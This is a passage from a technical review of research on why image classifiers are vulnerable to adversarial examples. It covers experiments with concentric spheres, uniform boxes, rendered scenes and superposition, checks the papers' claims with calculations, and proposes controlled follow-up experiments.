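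The thesis has not been peer reviewed. It compares a few fixed settings of each factor and does not search for the smallest change that causes errors. Its networks differ in size, training data and training method, so the advantage of DINOv2 and DINOv3 cannot be attributed to any one of these. Leinberger has published the images and code, so others can repeat the measurements.

Photographers rarely shoot a chair or a bin from directly overhead. Some failures, such as those on views from above, therefore probably come from gaps in the training photographs and would become less common if those gaps were filled. Madan and colleagues, however, found errors even in networks trained equally on every camera direction, and those errors showed no clear pattern across camera positions.

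## Changing the training data one property at a time

If a network still makes errors when its training images cover every camera direction equally, it may, for example, have too few images for the number of latent factors, or the images may have so many pixels that an attacker can always find some that the network handles badly. To separate such causes, an experimenter changes one property of the training data, trains new networks and repeats the attack. Much of this work uses artificial data far simpler than rendered scenes, because a formula then gives the correct class of every point.

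### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, used two classes of points in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A point's class depends only on its distance from the centre, so a rule that splits the classes at a distance of 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

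A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. It was then attacked with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the true class can't change and every point the attack reaches is in-distribution. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

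Errors can be this rare and this close because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near its equator, whichever direction is called north. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the height of a random point above or below the equator has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. If a network's errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere, the cap's edge is 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, and a typical point has to move only about that far to reach it.

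A cap is also the arrangement that keeps errors furthest from other points, by a known theorem in geometry. This gives a limit for every possible classifier. If a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows 0.23. Errors must become 100,000 times rarer for the distance to roughly double.

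Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the average distances for 60 trained networks, covering three architectures, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit. For the network with no test errors, it was slightly shorter than the limit. That network classified 10 million points on the inner sphere correctly, so its error rate was below about 3 in 10 million, which puts the limit at 0.22 or more.

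The limit explains why errors are close, but not why the network makes any. To study this, Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). It has one coefficient for each of 500 directions and is perfect only if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. It became perfect when trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range (325 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption), yet its estimated error rate was around $10^{-20}$. The effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out at almost all random points, but an attacker looks for the rare points where they don't.

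Training can even create such errors. When this network started training from a perfect solution, its average loss kept falling, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps. This happened because greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, while very rare points barely affect it.

A classifier trained on this data need not be vulnerable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. The method relies on the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are nearly always about $1.41r$ apart. Points on the inner sphere therefore have many neighbours within a distance slightly above 1.41, and points on the outer sphere have none.

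Ordinary networks fail more systematically. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) discusses networks that misclassify every training point once it is moved straight across to the other sphere, even though the moved points have the same distribution as fresh data. The paper traces this failure to the output bias, a constant that the network adds to its final score, and shows that choosing this constant sensibly removes the problem.

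### How far the spheres support the class-boundary explanation

Madan and colleagues cite the spheres to support the view that most high-dimensional data lie close to a true class boundary. But the gap between the spheres is 0.3 in any number of dimensions, so points are no closer to the other class in 500 dimensions than in 10. Their average distance from the network's errors did shrink, from about 0.7 in 100 dimensions to 0.18 in 500. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. The spheres are better evidence that, in high dimensions, a typical point is close to any region of moderate size, including a region of errors.

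Real images may not behave this way. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a similar limit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that none could explain its adversarial examples. They constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real convolutional network misclassified only 0.7% of the digits, but its errors were 1.3 away, much closer than its error rate required. The sphere extends equally in every direction, whereas the digits vary mostly along a few, which leaves room to put errors far from most of the data.

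### Two boxes of uniform data

Madan and colleagues tested the class-boundary explanation on another artificial task before turning to rendered objects. Every coordinate of a point is drawn uniformly from between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. The researchers trained five-layer networks, kept those with more than 99% accuracy, and used CMA-Search to look for misclassified points within the correct class's range.

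For small and medium training sets, the attack rate was close to 1.0, so the search found an error near almost every correctly classified point. The rate fell only after the training set passed a critical size. This size was almost 100 times larger in 100 dimensions than in 20, and in 500 dimensions 10 million training points were too few to reach it. Adding 20,000 of these errors to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions left the attack rate at 1.0.

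Madan and colleagues say the critical size grows exponentially, but two critical sizes are too few to establish this. Going from 100 to 500 dimensions would increase the critical size another 100-fold if it follows a power of the number of dimensions, but ten-billion-fold if it grows exponentially.

They plotted two-dimensional slices through the data to see where the errors were. The errors formed one continuous band beside the edge of the class's range, with no isolated errors elsewhere. They conclude that the errors come from the networks putting the class boundary in the wrong place, not from a poorly regularised function with scattered spikes.

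The slices are evidence against scattered spikes, but the edge of a class's range is not a boundary with the other class. The two classes' boxes are at least $10\sqrt{n}$ apart, which is 45 units in 20 dimensions and 224 in 500, so the classes move apart as the number of dimensions increases. Points get closer only to the edge of their own box, beyond which there are no data. The average distance to that edge is $10/(n+1)$, or 0.5 units in 20 dimensions and 0.02 in 500.

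A tilted decision boundary could produce the same band of errors. For example, a hypothetical classifier in 100 dimensions adds 60 of the coordinates, subtracts the other 40 and chooses the second class if the result is above 300. The result averages 0 for the first class and 600 for the second, with a standard deviation of 58, so only about one random point in ten million is misclassified. But a point with 10 in each of the 60 coordinates and −10 in each of the 40 belongs to the first class and scores 1,000, so it is misclassified. All such errors lie together towards one corner of the box. If the classifier instead added all 100 coordinates and used a threshold of 1,500, it would make no errors in either box. More training data might help networks in a similar way, by correcting weights that have the wrong sign.

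### How many networks does a comparison need?

Above the critical size, some networks were robust and others, trained in the same way, were not. To investigate why, Madan and colleagues started with a robust network trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions. They changed one of four sources of randomness at a time and kept the others fixed.

| What changed | Attack rate (mean ± standard deviation) |
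|---|---|
| Random choices in CMA-Search | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| Random order of training steps | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| Newly drawn training data | 0.08 ± 0.06 |
| New initial weights | 0.99 ± 0.03 |

New initial weights removed almost all the robustness, while the other changes had little effect. However, the original network had been chosen because it was robust. If only a few sets of initial weights lead to robust networks at this training set size, replacing one of those sets will nearly always make the network less robust. The experiment shows that the initial weights were necessary for this network's robustness. Testing whether they determine robustness in general would also require starting from vulnerable networks and checking whether new data or a new training order could make them robust.

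In a comparison of datasets, the sample size is the number of trained networks, because attacking more images does not average out the effect of a network's initial weights. If 10% of initial weights led to a robust network, five training runs would have a 59% chance of producing none. Detecting a rise from 10% to 50% would take about 20 networks for each version of the data, at the 5% significance level and with 80% power.

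Using the same initial weights for both versions should reduce this number. This is easy if only the content of the images changes. If the number of pixels changes, a fully connected network needs a first layer of a different size, so that layer cannot start with the same weights. A convolutional network can keep its filters because their size does not depend on the image size.

### Characters with a known manifold

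In the boxes, data fill the whole space, so every change within the range stays on the manifold. Experiments on images, however, need to separate errors on the manifold from errors off it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) did this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* with FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Six latent factors shift, shear, scale and rotate each letter. A differentiable program draws the 28 by 28 pixel image, so gradients can guide both a pixel attack and a scene search.

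They first measured how far pixel attacks move images off the manifold. For each attacked image, they searched for the most similar picture that the program could draw of the same letter in the same typeface. The closest match was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold.

This would be likely even if the attack did not favour off-manifold directions. The six factors account for only six of the 784 directions in pixel space, and a random change has on average less than 1% of its squared length in them, so it too leaves the manifold nearly at right angles. An experiment meant to show that attacks favour off-manifold directions should compare the attacks with random changes of the same size.

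Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks for each size. With more images, the test error and the success rate of the scene search both fell, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. They conclude that errors on the manifold are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data, and that robustness to pixel attacks is largely independent of generalisation.

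The first conclusion is partly a matter of definition, because any error on the manifold could turn up in a test set. But a low measured test error does not rule out errors nearby. The network trained on the spheres classified 20 million points correctly and still had such errors. Some of the errors may also be unavoidable, because FONTS rotates letters by up to 90 degrees either way, and an H turned by 90 degrees can look like an I with serifs.

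The second conclusion depends on the strength of the attack. The L-infinity bound was 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white. If nearly every attack succeeds at this strength, a modest improvement in robustness won't show up in the success rate. Stutz and colleagues partly address this problem with CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. They also measured the average size of the changes on that dataset and reached the same conclusion.

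Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on the errors found by the scene search, generating new ones throughout training to target the network's current weaknesses. This improved accuracy on new letters, especially when there were few training images. Madan and colleagues, who added a fixed batch of errors once, got a different result. When Stutz and colleagues trained against pixel attacks instead, the task became harder, and networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same accuracy.

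### The dimension gap

If ordinary pixel attacks work mostly by moving images off the data manifold, the number of directions in which the data don't vary may affect vulnerability more than the number of training images does. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) calls the number of such directions the dimension gap, which is $g = D - d$ for images that have $D$ pixel values but vary in only $d$ dimensions.

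Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that have trained until they converge. The data form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Within a cluster, the points vary in $d$ dimensions, and in the remaining dimensions they have a nearly constant offset, which differs between clusters and has a typical size of $\tau$ per dimension. Weights attached to those dimensions act like an extra constant on normal data, but an attacker can exploit them, as in the earlier linear example of off-manifold sensitivity. The theorem adds a prediction of how this sensitivity grows. With high probability, an attack succeeds with an off-manifold change $\delta$ of size

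$$\|\delta\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k g \tau^2}}\right), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of clusters in the smaller class. The assumptions require $\tau$ to shrink as pixels are added. As the gap grows, the L2 size therefore falls and then levels off, while the L-infinity size falls towards zero. The reason for the difference is that an attacker can spread the same L2 length over more pixels, so each pixel changes less.

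Haldar and colleagues tested the theory by changing each dimension separately. In simulated data with $d$ fixed at 100, off-manifold attacks needed smaller changes as $D$ grew. With $D$ fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as $d$ grew. They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which adds pixels without changing the digits or the distances between them. Wider borders made convolutional networks easier to attack under both norms, and the L2 size of the attacks levelled off as predicted. They found the same pattern under the L-infinity norm on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, when averaging over 30 training runs.

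Adding grey borders tests a case that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem gives each cluster its own offset, so the supposedly unused dimensions can help to predict the class. A border that is the same grey in every image can't help with this, but the networks still became more vulnerable.

It is less clear whether training creates this sensitivity or merely fails to remove it. Earlier work by Melamed and colleagues attributes it to random initial weights that training never corrects, but in simulations by Haldar and colleagues, smaller initial weights helped only slightly. Comparing black and grey borders in a fully connected network would test this directly. Black pixels have a value of zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient of their first-layer weights, which stay at their initial values unless weight decay shrinks them. If grey borders increased vulnerability much more than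 black ones, training would be responsible for the difference.

Another experiment used photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. Networks were more vulnerable at higher resolutions, although the estimated dimension of the data barely changed. But the attacks had a fixed L-infinity bound, which allows changes of greater L2 length at higher resolutions. An image with 320 pixels per side has 25 times as many values as one with 64, so the maximum L2 length is five times as large. The result does not show whether networks are also more vulnerable at higher resolutions when the L2 length is fixed.

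### When removing dimensions does not help

Compressing images to their main directions of variation has not made networks robust, although removing unused dimensions should do so if those dimensions cause vulnerability. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on how networks learn. It redefines on-manifold features as those that vary a lot and off-manifold features as those that vary little.

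They give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. In these cases, the beak tells them apart. A network that has learned wing length well and the beak only weakly may classify every example correctly but place its decision boundary so close to some of them that a small change moves them across it.

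Gradient descent tends to produce such networks because it learns features with low variance more slowly. As a simplified case, suppose the loss is quadratic and one feature has 100 times the variance of another. The higher-variance feature limits the step size. If the step size lets the network learn that feature in one step, the error in the other feature's weight shrinks by only 1% per step, so removing 90% of it takes about 230 steps.

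If this explanation is right and high-variance features don't fully separate the classes, longer training should increase robustness even after accuracy has stopped improving. Experimenters can test this without changing the images. In a two-dimensional example, Haldar and colleagues show a network's decision boundary still moving away from the data long after training and test accuracy reached 100%. They also report large gains in robustness from long training and from second-order optimisers, which adjust the step size for each direction. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, reduced these gains. Their theorems cover only linear models, including two-layer linear networks, so the case for image networks depends on the experiments.

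Rendered scenes would suit a further test in which the correct class depends on a factor that has little effect on the pixels, such as the hue of a small object, while a factor that has a large effect, such as ground hue, predicts the class in 90% of images. If the explanation is right, longer training should help much less when that share is raised to 100%.

### Changing only the resolution

In the largest experiment on the number of pixels, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*) shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Their three datasets were photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures from 10 image generators, where the task was to name the generator. They used four architectures and four training methods or defences, and trained one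 network for each combination of these with a dataset and an image size, 192 in total.

For the most robust network at each size, the table gives the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last two columns convert the mean squared change to an L2 length by multiplying it by the number of pixel values and taking the square root.

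| Images | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 6 to 23, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of pixels grows. But the L2 length rose in all three rows, which seems to imply the opposite.

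A hypothetical network can help decide between the two measures. Suppose it averages every 400-pixel-wide image down to a width of 64 pixels before classifying it. To fool it, an attacker would have to produce the same change in the small image as when attacking a 64-pixel network directly. The mean squared change would stay the same, and the L2 length would be 6.25 times as large. The actual L2 lengths rose only by factors of 1.3 to 2.6, so the high-resolution networks were easier to fool than the hypothetical one would be, although they were usually more accurate on unaltered images.

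Part of the reported fall comes from comparing different architectures. The most robust network for seeds was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at 400. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at both sizes, the fall is about 6-fold instead of 15-fold. Each combination also has only one network, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

One of the four architectures uses CLIP, which resizes every image to 224 pixels, so it serves as an unplanned control for the size of the network's input. In the food images, the mean squared change needed to fool its undefended version still fell more than 6-fold as image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The network's input size can't explain this drop. One possible reason is that larger images give the attacker finer control, since changes to a 64 by 64 image become smooth patterns when enlarged. Another is that the sharper images led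 the classifier to rely on fine detail.

The study also provides evidence against one mathematical explanation for adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues proved that they are unavoidable in high dimensions if the images of each class are spread widely enough through pixel space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume each class occupies by fitting a box around its images, and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as pixels are added. At these volumes, the theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for mean squared changes above about 0.2, thousands of times larger than real attacks need. The boxes may be too small, because each was fitted to tens of thousands of altered copies of only a few hundred or a few thousand original images. Even so, the theorem's main assumption, that classes are widely spread, looks doubtful for real images.

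They acknowledge that their results do not show whether high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the network architecture is responsible. Shrinking a photograph removes detail as well as pixels, so more than the resolution changed.

### Where the explanations disagree

The spheres and boxes show that a dimension gap is not necessary for vulnerability, since the spheres fill 499 of 500 dimensions and the boxes fill all of theirs. The grey borders show that vulnerability can grow while the classes stay equally far apart. Neither result shows which cause matters most for images. A renderer lets researchers change the number of latent factors, pixels and training images separately, and the explanations imply different effects for these changes.

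| Change to the training data | Class boundary | Dimension gap | Number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images of the same kind | Errors move further away | No effect on pixel attacks | No effect on pixel attacks |
| More latent factors vary, same number of pixels | Errors move closer unless there are many more images | Pixel attacks need larger changes | No effect on pixel attacks |
| Same scenes with a plain grey border | No effect | Pixel attacks need smaller changes | Pixel attacks need smaller changes |
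| Same scenes rendered at higher resolution | No effect on scene searches | Pixel attacks need smaller changes | Pixel attacks need smaller changes |

Stutz and colleagues found that adding training images reduced errors on the manifold but had no clear effect on pixel attacks. This fits the class-boundary explanation for scene searches and either of the other two explanations for pixel attacks.

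Varying more latent factors is the most informative change, because the explanations based on class boundaries and on the dimension gap predict opposite effects on robustness. Two experiments on non-image data also gave opposite results. Haldar and colleagues found that robustness rose with the number of data dimensions in simulated vectors. Madan and colleagues found that it fell in data drawn from boxes, but the number of inputs rose at the same time.

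An experimenter could render four training sets of scenes like those in 3DIdent, varying 2, 4, 7 or all 10 factors and keeping the rest at the middle of their range. A network trained on each set would predict which half of its arc the spotlight is on. Rendering four sets of 50,000 images would take about 111 hours at the speed Zimmermann and colleagues report. The task gets harder as more factors vary, so the comparison should use networks with equal accuracy on unaltered images. Reaching that accuracy may require more images in the sets where more factors vary.

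Resolution needs its own control because rendering a scene at 256 pixels instead of 64 adds both pixels and detail. To add only pixels, the scene can be rendered at 64 and each pixel repeated in a 4 by 4 block. If the two versions are equally easy to attack, the number of pixels is the likely cause. If the detailed version is easier to attack, the network has probably learned to rely on fine patterns, which would fit the explanation based on non-robust features. Repeating both tests with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer would show how much the results depend on the architecture.

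## Changing the task or the internal representation while the images stay the same

An experimenter can also keep the images the same and change the network's task or how it represents information internally. This could test whether a network that recovers the true causes of an image, such as the teapot's position and the light's colour, is harder to fool than one that relies on any pattern that predicts the label. 3DIdent is a good starting point because researchers have already measured how well encoders recover its latent factors.

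### How well encoders recover the latent factors

Zimmermann and colleagues compared their encoders' outputs with the stored factors in two ways. For R², they fitted a linear map from the outputs to the factors and calculated how much of the factors' variation it explains. An encoder can score 100% even if each output is a mixture of several factors, because the linear map can separate them. For the mean correlation coefficient, they paired each output with one factor and averaged the correlations, so this score is high only if each output follows a single factor.

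| Training | R² | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the true factors as labels | 98.67% | 99.33% |
| Contrastive, outputs confined to a box | 96.73% | 98.31% |
| Contrastive, outputs unrestricted | 96.43% | 54.94% |
| Contrastive, outputs confined to a sphere | 65.74% | 42.44% |
| Contrastive, sphere, with pairs made by distorting images | 45.51% | 46.34% |

Restricting the encoder's output to a box works best because each factor in 3DIdent has a fixed range, so together the factors fill a box. An encoder whose output is restricted to a sphere cannot reproduce that shape. An unrestricted encoder keeps nearly all the information about the factors but mixes them together.

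*Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* reports slightly better results from a modified loss, with an R² of 98.08% and a mean correlation of 98.98%. With outputs confined to a box, three of its four losses scored above 97%, while the fourth, which seemed to be numerically unstable, reached 74.92%.

These percentages are easier to judge as errors. A factor that is uniform over its range has a standard deviation of 29% of the range. An R² of 96.73% leaves 3.27% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is

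$$\sqrt{0.0327} \times 0.29 \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5% of the range, which is 9 degrees for a rotation angle. For the encoder trained on distorted images, the typical error is 21% of the range. Always guessing the middle would give 29%.

### Why accurate recovery does not guarantee robustness

The theorem behind these encoders concerns the combination of the encoder $f$ and the renderer $g$. If the factors and image pairs follow the assumed distributions and training reaches the lowest possible loss with unlimited examples, then

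$$f(g(z)) = Az + b$$

for every setting $z$ of the factors, with an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant $b$. The equation covers only images that the renderer can produce. It places no limit on the encoder's output for an image with an attacker's speckled pattern on it.

The earlier linear example, in which a network read a corner that was always black, had the same gap. To see it for any encoder, let $M$ be the image manifold, $u$ a fixed direction in the output space and $K$ any positive number, and define a second encoder

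$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + K\,\mathrm{dist}(x, M)^2\,u.$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}(x, M)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that the renderer can produce. This distance is zero for every rendered image, so the two encoders have identical outputs, losses and scores on 3DIdent. But a pixel attack that moves an image a small distance $\varepsilon$ perpendicular to the manifold adds $K\varepsilon^2$ to the shift in the second encoder's output, and $K$ can be as large as we like. The training procedure and the architecture determine which of these encoders a researcher gets, so only an attack can show how sensitive that encoder is.

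Exact recovery of the factors would protect against scene searches, because a small change in the factors would always produce a proportionate change in the outputs. But the measured scores are only averages. Suppose an encoder estimated a factor perfectly in 99% of images and was wrong by half the factor's range in the other 1%. Its R² would be 97%, slightly above the best score of Zimmermann and colleagues. A scene search could look for those rare images, and the largest error it found near each test scene would be more informative than another average.

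There appear to be no published pixel attacks on networks trained on 3DIdent or Causal3DIdent, so how robust these encoders are is unknown.

### A comparison that isolates knowledge of the scene

Testing whether recovering the latent factors helps against adversarial examples requires attacking two networks that differ in how much they recover and in little else. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) trained two such networks on Causal3DIdent. They trained the first with InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, which assumes that all factors vary equally between the two images of a training pair. When some factors vary much more than others, the encoder tends to discard the more variable ones. They trained the second with AnInfoNCE, a version that learns a weight for each output dimension, which allows the encoder to keep those factors.

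The table gives the accuracy of class predictions made from the encoders' outputs, along with R² for a linear map and a nonlinear one.

| Loss | How the training pairs differ | Class accuracy | R², linear | R², nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Distorted images | 100% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| AnInfoNCE | Distorted images | 84% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| InfoNCE | Changed latent factors | 100% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
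| AnInfoNCE | Changed latent factors | 100% | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The encoders in the last two rows have the same architecture and the same perfect class accuracy, but the AnInfoNCE encoder retains far more information about the scene. An experimenter could attack the class predictions of both with the same bound on pixel changes. If retaining this information protects a classifier, the AnInfoNCE encoder should be more robust.

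The two losses may also differ in other ways, so the test is worth repeating with ordinary supervised training. One network would learn only the class, a second would learn the class and all the latent factors, and a third would learn the class and the average brightness of ten patches of the image. If the third network became as robust as the second, the benefit would come from having more outputs to learn rather than from knowledge of the scene.

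Such comparisons need networks of equal accuracy, which are harder to obtain for photographs. On CIFAR-10, Rusak and colleagues used each encoder to predict which distortions an image had undergone. Their average accuracy was 57.7% with the InfoNCE encoder and 80.5% with the AnInfoNCE encoder, where guessing gives 50%. Class accuracy was lower with AnInfoNCE, at 88.4% compared with 90.9% for InfoNCE.

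### Keeping the factors separate

A representation is disentangled if each output follows one factor. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues as evidence that disentangled representations improve robustness. The box and unrestricted encoders for 3DIdent seem ideal for testing this, because their R² scores are almost equal but their mean correlations are 98.31% and 54.94%, respectively.

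But mixing the outputs cannot by itself affect the robustness of the estimated factors. Suppose a disentangled encoder $f$ is followed by a linear map $L$ that gives the estimates. A mixed encoder $Bf$, for an invertible matrix $B$, needs the map $LB^{-1}$, and

$$LB^{-1}(Bf(x)) = Lf(x)$$

for every image, attacked or not. The two systems make identical estimates, so an attack that succeeds against one succeeds against the other.

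If the box encoder were still more robust, the reason would have to be something else that changed during training, such as its response to off-manifold patterns. The same applies to studies that compare disentangled networks with ordinary ones. An experimenter can test whether disentanglement is responsible by mixing the disentangled network's outputs after training, fitting a new linear map and repeating the attack. By the equation above, the network's robustness will not change. Disentanglement could matter more if a nonlinear classifier is trained on the outputs, since the classifier might learn a different function from mixed factors.

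### Superposition in a small network

Under superposition, the features that a layer stores, such as "has fur" or "is metallic", have overlapping directions. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ in the layer, and an image that contains the feature with strength $a_i$ adds $a_i v_i$ to the layer's activations $h$. If the directions have length 1, reading feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

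Researchers call this sum interference. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one image. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many features at once.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this with an artificial task that has $k$ classes. Each class has one or more inputs between 0 and 1, many of them zero, that count as evidence for it, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. The network compresses the inputs $x$ into $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and then calculates a score for each class, $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_c$ can't all be at right angles to each other. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

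The best attack has a simple formula. To change the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker has to raise $z_k - z_j$. A change $\delta$ in the inputs raises it by

$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e\delta = \delta \cdot W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

For a fixed L2 length $\varepsilon$, this product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector it multiplies:

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)}{\|W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)\|}$$

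Each input therefore changes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$. Inputs unrelated to either class also change if their directions overlap with this difference.

A hypothetical network with three classes and two dimensions makes this concrete. Each class has one input, and the network uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) both to store the inputs and to read the classes. Stevinson and colleagues use this arrangement as an illustration, and the input values below are invented. The scores of the first two classes differ by

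$$z_1 - z_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 1.41\,x_3.$$

For the inputs (0.3, 0.4, 0), the difference is −0.1 and the network correctly chooses class 2. Raising the third input to 0.1 makes the difference +0.04, so the network chooses class 1, even though class 2 still has the most evidence. The smallest successful attack changes all three inputs and has a length of just over 0.05. If the layer had three dimensions and the directions were at right angles, the term with $x_3$ would disappear. The attacker would then have to make $x_1$ larger than $x_2$, which would also change the correct answer.

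### Evidence that the overlap causes the errors

PGD found nearly the same changes as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero. A version of the network with a nonlinear output gave 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes.

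This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The formula and PGD would also agree in a linear network without overlap. Better evidence comes from changing the overlap. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks caused an error while leaving the correct class unchanged. The next table gives robust accuracy as the number of classes per dimension rises.

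| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes could lower robust accuracy even without overlap, because the second-ranked class tends to be closer to the top-ranked one when there are more classes. But the number of classes can't explain the whole table, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave only 11.1%.

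In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. This test changed the representation itself, and the attacks changed as the formula implies. The attacks were probably also strong enough, since PGD can easily find the best direction in such a simple network.

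### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack designed for one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Stevinson and colleagues propose that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. The best attack depends only on the overlaps between directions, and rotating all directions together leaves those overlaps unchanged. For a rotation or reflection $Q$, where $Q^{\top}Q = I$,

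$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

so two networks with rotated versions of the same arrangement have the same best attack.

To test this, the experiment varied how often the inputs for different classes were active together and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition. The similarity score below is for networks with 6 classes and 2 dimensions.

| Inputs that tend to be active together | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
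|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Regular patterns in the data reduce the number of good arrangements, so separately trained networks learn nearly the same one. However, the experiment changed the data as well as the arrangements, so attacks might transfer better in the last condition for some other reason. Comparing pairs of networks within the first condition would avoid this problem. If the explanation is right, attacks should transfer more often between the few pairs that happened to learn similar arrangements.

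Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs arranged the classes in similar ways in every run. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the classes were almost equally spaced and their order differed between runs. Another test is therefore whether attacks transfer less between the pretrained networks, as they should if the arrangement of classes in the last layer is what makes attacks transfer.

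### Narrowing the last layer of image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next inserted a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers. They trained five networks at each width on the same images, so only the representation and the random start varied. For every successful attack, they compared the change in each class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because an attack changes those scores by design.

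On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the actual and implied pushes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. A convolutional network and an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention, showed the same trend. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that attacks on image classifiers exploit interference.

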